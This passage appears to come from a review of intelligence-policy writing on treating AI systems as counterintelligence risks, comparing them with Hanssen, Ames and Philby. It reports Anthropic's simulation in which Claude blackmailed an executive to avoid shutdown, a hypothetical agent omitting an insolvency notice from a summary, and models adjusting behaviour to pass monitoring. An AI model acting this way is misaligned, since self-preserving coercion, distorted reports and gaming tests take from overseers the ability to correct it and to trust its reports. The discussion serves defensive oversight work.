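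Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, argues that such systems are a problem for counterintelligence, the work of protecting a service from spies, including those on its own staff. She begins with a June 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave Claude control of a fictional company's email. Claude learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar simulations, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. Graves reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero, but she thinks it would be a mistake to find that reassuring. She is concerned about what happens when an institution gives a system legitimate access and then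 can't see how the system uses it.

She compares this with three officers who spied for Moscow:

- Robert Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence and betrayed American operations and sources for more than two decades. Routine monitoring did not catch him. The FBI identified him after obtaining evidence from a Russian source.
- Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means. Colleagues missed or explained away the warning signs, and investigators eventually caught him through his finances, reports from sources and an inquiry across agencies.
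- Kim Philby rose to head the anti-Soviet counterintelligence section of Britain's MI6 and later became its chief liaison to US intelligence in Washington.

All three men would have passed a check of origin. Philby's reports really did come from him, and MI6 really had appointed him. Graves considers him the closest parallel to an AI system because, besides stealing secrets, he worked where information was turned into judgments, and could see which sources mattered and which doubts were beginning to surface. A model that selects and ranks reports before an analyst reads them has a similar influence, even if it has no motive. If the accounts agent left the insolvency notice out of the owner's morning summary, the summary would mislead her even if every item in it were genuine.

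The comparison is limited because a model may distort information without a motive. Philby's deceptions served one employer, so an investigator who suspected him could ask which decisions had favoured Moscow. A badly trained model may distort its summaries in ways that benefit nobody, which makes the distortions harder to find by looking for a beneficiary. The methods that caught Ames and Hanssen also don't transfer easily, since a model has no bank account and may have no foreign handler whose colleagues could give it away. Those methods would still be useful against a person who had tampered with the model.

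### Repeated vetting or ordinary security

Graves proposes that each agency employ its own AI counterintelligence officers, separate from the companies that supply the models. They would track which datasets each AI agent had accessed and which products it had helped shape. They would also look for differences between the agent's routine and high-stakes work, and compare its answers with what inspection tools revealed. She expects most anomalies to have innocent explanations.

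The officers would also re-examine models periodically, as agencies do with cleared staff. A model that passed when the agency bought it would need new checks as threats, training methods and the model's tasks changed. If a fault can appear at any time and the next test always catches it, yearly tests leave it in place for six months on average, and monthly tests for about two weeks. Because models are much cheaper to test than people, an agency could also repeat the tests after every update.

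Others would rely on testing and ordinary security. An unsigned commentary in The Cipher Brief, which is not a reply to Graves, recommends that organisations keep an inventory of AI uses and the decisions they affect, and record where data came from and what happened to it. It also recommends testing models on the actual mission, including with poisoned documents, and monitoring them after deployment, with clear thresholds for withdrawing a tool. People would remain accountable for the results. This approach covers much of what Graves wants, including continued checks. It also avoids treating a software fault as suspected treachery, which could lead investigators to look for an enemy who doesn't exist.

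Graves calls testing and cybersecurity necessary but doubts that they are enough, for two reasons. First, a subject that understands the monitoring can adjust its behavior to pass, as Ames did with the polygraph, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks. Second, when a lab patches a model, the reports that the faulty version helped to write stay in circulation, and only the agency can work out which judgments to reopen. ICD 505 requires agencies to register their models, but a register would identify those judgments only if it also recorded what each model had influenced.

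Both additions seem worth making, whether or not anyone calls them counterintelligence. The organisation in the Cipher Brief commentary could make the second by extending its inventory to finished products. The first is harder, because testers can't be sure that a model mistakes a test for real work. It is also unclear how much harm this would prevent, since Graves draws on engineered simulations and examples of human spies, and describes no case in which a working model distorted an intelligence assessment.

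### Tested human sources

Mulligan expects human sources to become more valuable as AI fills electronic channels with fakes. Suppose an adversary makes ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value, and nobody can tell them apart by listening. An intercepted call then has a 1 in 11 chance of being real, or about 9%. An agent inside the adversary's government might know that a call took place. He could then provide evidence that the intercepted content is genuine, even without knowing what the speakers said. If he confirms 80% of the real calls and wrongly confirms 5% of the fake ones (again, invented figures), his confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the chance that the call is real to about 62%.

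In June, RAND's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World* (2026) made the same argument for a wider audience. The argument depends on the agent being honest, and Mulligan expects AI to make dishonest agents more common and harder to detect. He answers that case officers can build and test a source's reliability over time. That gives human sources an advantage over an anonymous recording, but a good record can also make an officer less cautious, as shown by the two sources in The Cipher Brief who were right for months.

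Mulligan's article carries a notice that his views are not the government's, but CIA leaders have also defended the human role while speeding up their use of AI. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, told technology companies on 30 June that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct its course as it went. He said that more officers would have to become as comfortable with code as with handling human sources, and that only people could decide which path to follow. Buying new technology for the whole agency had taken as long as 24 months, plus at least nine for a security assessment. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months, but Ratcliffe did not say whether that includes the assessment. If it does, the agency has much less time to examine a model before using it, which makes repeated checks afterwards more important.

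On 8 September Ellis said that the CIA was already giving officers advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. He also said that it was bringing in its largest class of officers in 20 years for the Directorate of Operations, which recruits and runs human sources.
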